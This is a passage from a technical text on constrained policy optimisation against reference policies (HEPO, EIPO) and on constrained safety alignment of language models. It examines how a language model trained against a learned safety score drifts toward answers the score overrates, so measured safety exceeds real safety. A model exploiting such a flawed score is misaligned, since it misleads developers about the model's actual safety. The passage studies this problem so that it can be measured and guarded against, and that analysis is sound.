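If training found exact maximisers, HEPO's constraint would be redundant. Changing the objective from H to J + H raises the weight on the task return from 0 to 1, and, as shown earlier for bisection, raising the weight on a return never lowers the maximising policy's value of that return. The unconstrained maximiser of J + H therefore meets the threshold J(π_H), and the optimal multiplier is zero. The concern in the first section, that a robot might trade speed for a more human gait, is justified only when training falls short of a maximum.

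Training evidently falls short, since the unconstrained sum did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, which is impossible for exact maximisers. In HEPO, a positive λ is a sign that π has fallen behind a policy it should be able to match, and raising the task reward's weight is a way to get π improving again. The multiplier is therefore a training aid, and its value doesn't measure the trade-off a requirement imposes, unlike in the four-policy example.

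A test of different weights on the heuristic supports this reading. On three tasks, the plain sum was sensitive to the weight, while HEPO did well over a wide range of weights.

### A threshold that moves during training

The theory in the earlier sections assumes that the threshold b is fixed. In HEPO, b is the task return of the current π_H, which changes in every round, so the dual function changes too and λ follows a moving minimum.

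The earlier bound on signed violation still holds, because its proof uses only the update rule, but the threshold in it is now the average over training. If π_H's task return climbs steadily from 0 to 10, the average threshold is 5, so a mixture of all the trained policies can satisfy the bound with a return of about 5, half of π_H's final return.

The last policy can also stay below a rising threshold. If the right multiplier rises by s in every round, the plain update matches that rise only when η times the shortfall equals s, so the policy stays s/η below the threshold. With HEPO's step size of 0.01 and a multiplier that has to rise by 0.001 per round, the shortfall is 0.1, and it disappears only when the threshold stops rising.

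The threshold, J(π_H), can also fall. A policy trained only on a heuristic may find ways to earn more heuristic reward while doing worse at the task, which lowers J(π_H) and loosens the constraint just when the heuristic has become misleading. The threshold also depends on π because the two policies share data. If π collects uninformative runs, π_H learns less from them and the threshold is lower.

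If π_H settles well before training ends, the threshold is practically constant from then on, and the usual theory applies to the remaining rounds, though it doesn't fully cover neural networks. For a firmer standard, an analyst can save the best π_H from training and compare the final policy with it, or train a separate baseline first, which takes more work.

*CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) also moves the threshold, but without a second policy. It updates the constraint according to the agent's own learning progress. The reward for each step is the task reward plus an exploration bonus, with the bonus divided by max(λ, 1). Here too, the multiplier can reduce the bonus but can't raise it above its starting weight. At λ = 10, the bonus has a tenth of that weight.

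### EIPO and the choice of reference policy

HEPO developed from a method for games in which rewards are hard to find. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play almost never scores, so researchers add an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. In easier games, the same bonus distracts the player from scoring. To keep the benefit without the distraction, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) proposed extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO), which maximises the task return plus the bonus, subject to the task return being as high as that of the best policy for the task reward alone.

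Taken literally, this threshold is the highest task return any policy can reach, so the bonus only breaks ties among policies that are optimal for the task. No policy is strictly feasible, so there may be no finite multiplier that enforces the constraint, as in the earlier example where the baseline was the best possible policy. In practice nobody knows the best task return, so EIPO uses a second policy that trains on the task reward at the same time. The threshold therefore moves during training, as it does in HEPO.

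| | EIPO | HEPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Trained on the task reward | Trained on the heuristic reward |
| Threshold if training were exact | The highest possible task return | A level that the unconstrained solution already meets |
| Starting multiplier | 0.5 | 0 |
| Collection of runs | One policy at a time, in alternating stages | Both policies in every round |
| Update of the multiplier | When the new policy stops improving | Every round |

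EIPO's multiplier starts above zero, so it can fall at first, which gives the bonus relatively more influence. In a small navigation task, the multiplier fell for about the first half-million steps, while the agent explored, and rose after about a million, once the agent had found the reward. It also rose over time in most of the Atari games that Chen and colleagues tried, but fell in some.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. It beat training on the task reward alone in 65% of comparisons, while a fixed bonus did so in only 49%. A method that kept the two policies similar but had no constraint did no better than a fixed bonus with rescaled task rewards, which suggests that the constraint itself contributed to EIPO's gain. In the games where exploration bonuses help most, EIPO and the rescaled fixed bonus had nearly the same average score (436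 and 427, with very wide confidence intervals). The gains were less consistent with a different kind of bonus, and Chen and colleagues say that the multiplier's settings may depend on the bonus.

Three years later, Lee and colleagues found that EIPO did better than task-only training on their robots but did not improve on the heuristic policy. They also ran HEPO on three tasks with EIPO's reference policy in the constraint. This version still did better than task-only training, but much worse than HEPO with the heuristic reference and sometimes worse than heuristic-only training. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, with the exploration bonus as its heuristic, HEPO did better than EIPO. Using a fifth of the training data, HEPO also matched the published result for a fixed bonus.

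Each constraint is weakest when its reference policy fails to learn. If task-only training never finds a reward in the game, EIPO's threshold is zero and every policy meets it. Likewise, if the heuristic sends the arm away from the cabinet, π_H never opens it and every policy satisfies HEPO's constraint. A designer who doubts both rewards could require the new policy to match both references, with a multiplier for each, but would then have to train three policies.

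The reference also determines what a successful result means. Beating π_H shows that the new policy is better than one trained in a particular way, which may matter little to a manager whose robot currently uses a different policy. She could put her own policy in the constraint instead, and its return would stay fixed.

### A language model that must be safer than its predecessor

A language model is a policy too: the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Developers often train such models to earn a high score for helpfulness, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, added the constraint

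(average safety score of π) − (average safety score of π_ref) ≥ m,

where π_ref is the reference model and m is a margin chosen by the developer. The threshold b is the reference model's safety score plus m. The reference model doesn't change during training, so neither does the threshold.

Developers usually learn safety scores from people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people call the first answer safer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its score minus the second answer's. Adding 3 to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore leaves all the predictions unchanged. A policy could meet or miss a fixed requirement such as "average at least 5" because of these arbitrary constants, but comparing it with a baseline on the same prompts cancels them. The margin over the baseline also has a rough meaning. If the scores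 fit the model exactly and one answer scores 2.8 higher than another, people would call it the safer one 94% of the time.

Repeatedly retraining a language model to adjust λ takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using the penalty for moving away from π_ref, which gives the dual function a formula that needs answers only from the reference model, as explained earlier. They drew 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them for helpfulness and safety, and solved for λ before any training. They could reuse the same scores for other margins. To train the model once with the resulting λ, they sampled pairs of answers, used helpfulness plus λ times safety to generate an artificial preference for each pair, and applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on such pairs without reinforcement learning.

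The number of answers per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The estimate of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially for large margins. A likely reason is that the formula can only reweight answers that the reference model has produced. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 is 2.6 above it. With few answers, a high margin requires a very large λ and may be impossible to reach. Overestimating λ makes the model safer than required but less helpful, which is the better direction of error for a safety requirement.

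The experiments used a seven-billion-parameter version of the Alpaca model, which gives both harmless and unsafe answers. Huang and colleagues tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4 and measured the trained models on prompts from a separate test set, with two answers per prompt. The formula predicted the improvement in safety well, and Huang and colleagues describe the constraints as "nearly satisfied". When the multiplier is positive, the most one can expect is an improvement exactly equal to the margin, so small misses are natural. A developer who needs the full margin would have to train for a larger one and then apply a held-out test, as Chittepu and colleagues did in 2025 for a fixed limit on harm.

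Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4-turbo to compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. Models trained with a higher λ won more often on safety and less often on helpfulness. At any given level of helpfulness, their method was safer than the others they compared, including one that updated λ throughout training.

Repeated updates still require a lot of training in later work. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) updates λ between rounds of preference training under a limit on average cost. The paper proves its guarantee for a mixture that draws one of the K trained models at random. The part of the error bound that comes from the search for λ is the starting multiplier times the largest cost, divided by √K. If that product is 1, reducing this part to 0.1 requires training 100 language models.

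*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) steers the model's choice of words during generation, without changing its weights. It also derives a multiplier λ from the dual problem, but finds the usual iterative search for λ takes too much computation at that stage.

### Learned scores in place of the guarded return

In HEPO, the guarded return is the task reward, which comes directly from the simulator, and the unreliable heuristic appears only in the objective. In the language-model experiments, the guarded return is a score from a learned model, so the constraint applies to that score. Any guarantee about actual safety depends on how well the score tracks safety.

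Huang and colleagues prove that the true shortfall is at most proportional to ε, the typical error in the learned score difference between two answers. But ε measures this error on answers from the reference model, and training moves the new model towards answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose the new model makes a tenth of the reference model's answers ten times as likely and never gives the rest. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error in the measured improvement to about 2.1ε. If the new model instead makes a hundredth of the answers a hundred times as likely, the limit is about 7ε. With ε = 1 and a margin of 2.8, a new model that seems to meet the margin would still be safer than the reference model in the first case, but could be less safe in the second.

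Training also tends to push the error in the wrong direction, because it favours answers whose safety the learned model overrates. If these errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and unrelated to everything else, training with multiplier λ and penalty weight β makes the average safety score too high by

λσ²/β.

With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.1, values from Huang and colleagues' experiments, an error of σ = 0.5 inflates the score by about 1.9, most of a margin of 2.8. Raising the margin requires a larger λ, which inflates the score further, so the developer can't count on getting the extra protection she asks for.

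Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal this problem if the same learned model scores the answers. Huang and colleagues used one safety model to choose λ, label the training pairs and check the margin, so their finding that the constraints were nearly satisfied is about that model's scores. The comparison by GPT-4-turbo is better evidence that safety actually improved, because a different model did the judging. But it measures how often the new model won, so it can't confirm a margin of 2.8 points.

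Huang and colleagues also have a version for developers who have preference data but no score models. It first trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then scores an answer by how much each model's training changed the answer's log-probability. If the two models are perfectly trained, this equals the true score up to a constant for each prompt. The models weren't perfectly trained, and this version did slightly worse in the GPT-4-turbo comparison. Huang and colleagues didn't check whether it met its margins, since it has no safety score model to check them with.

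Some requirements for language models don't need a learned score. Suppose a developer wants shorter answers to mathematics problems without losing accuracy. The nominal return is the negative of the answer's length, the guarded return is the share of correct answers, and the threshold is the reference model's share. A program can check each answer against a known solution, so there is no learned judge for training to exploit. The model may still do well on the training problems and worse on new ones. Measured accuracy also has sampling error. If a model solves 80% of 500 new problems, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, so the developer couldn't reliably detect a loss of one point.
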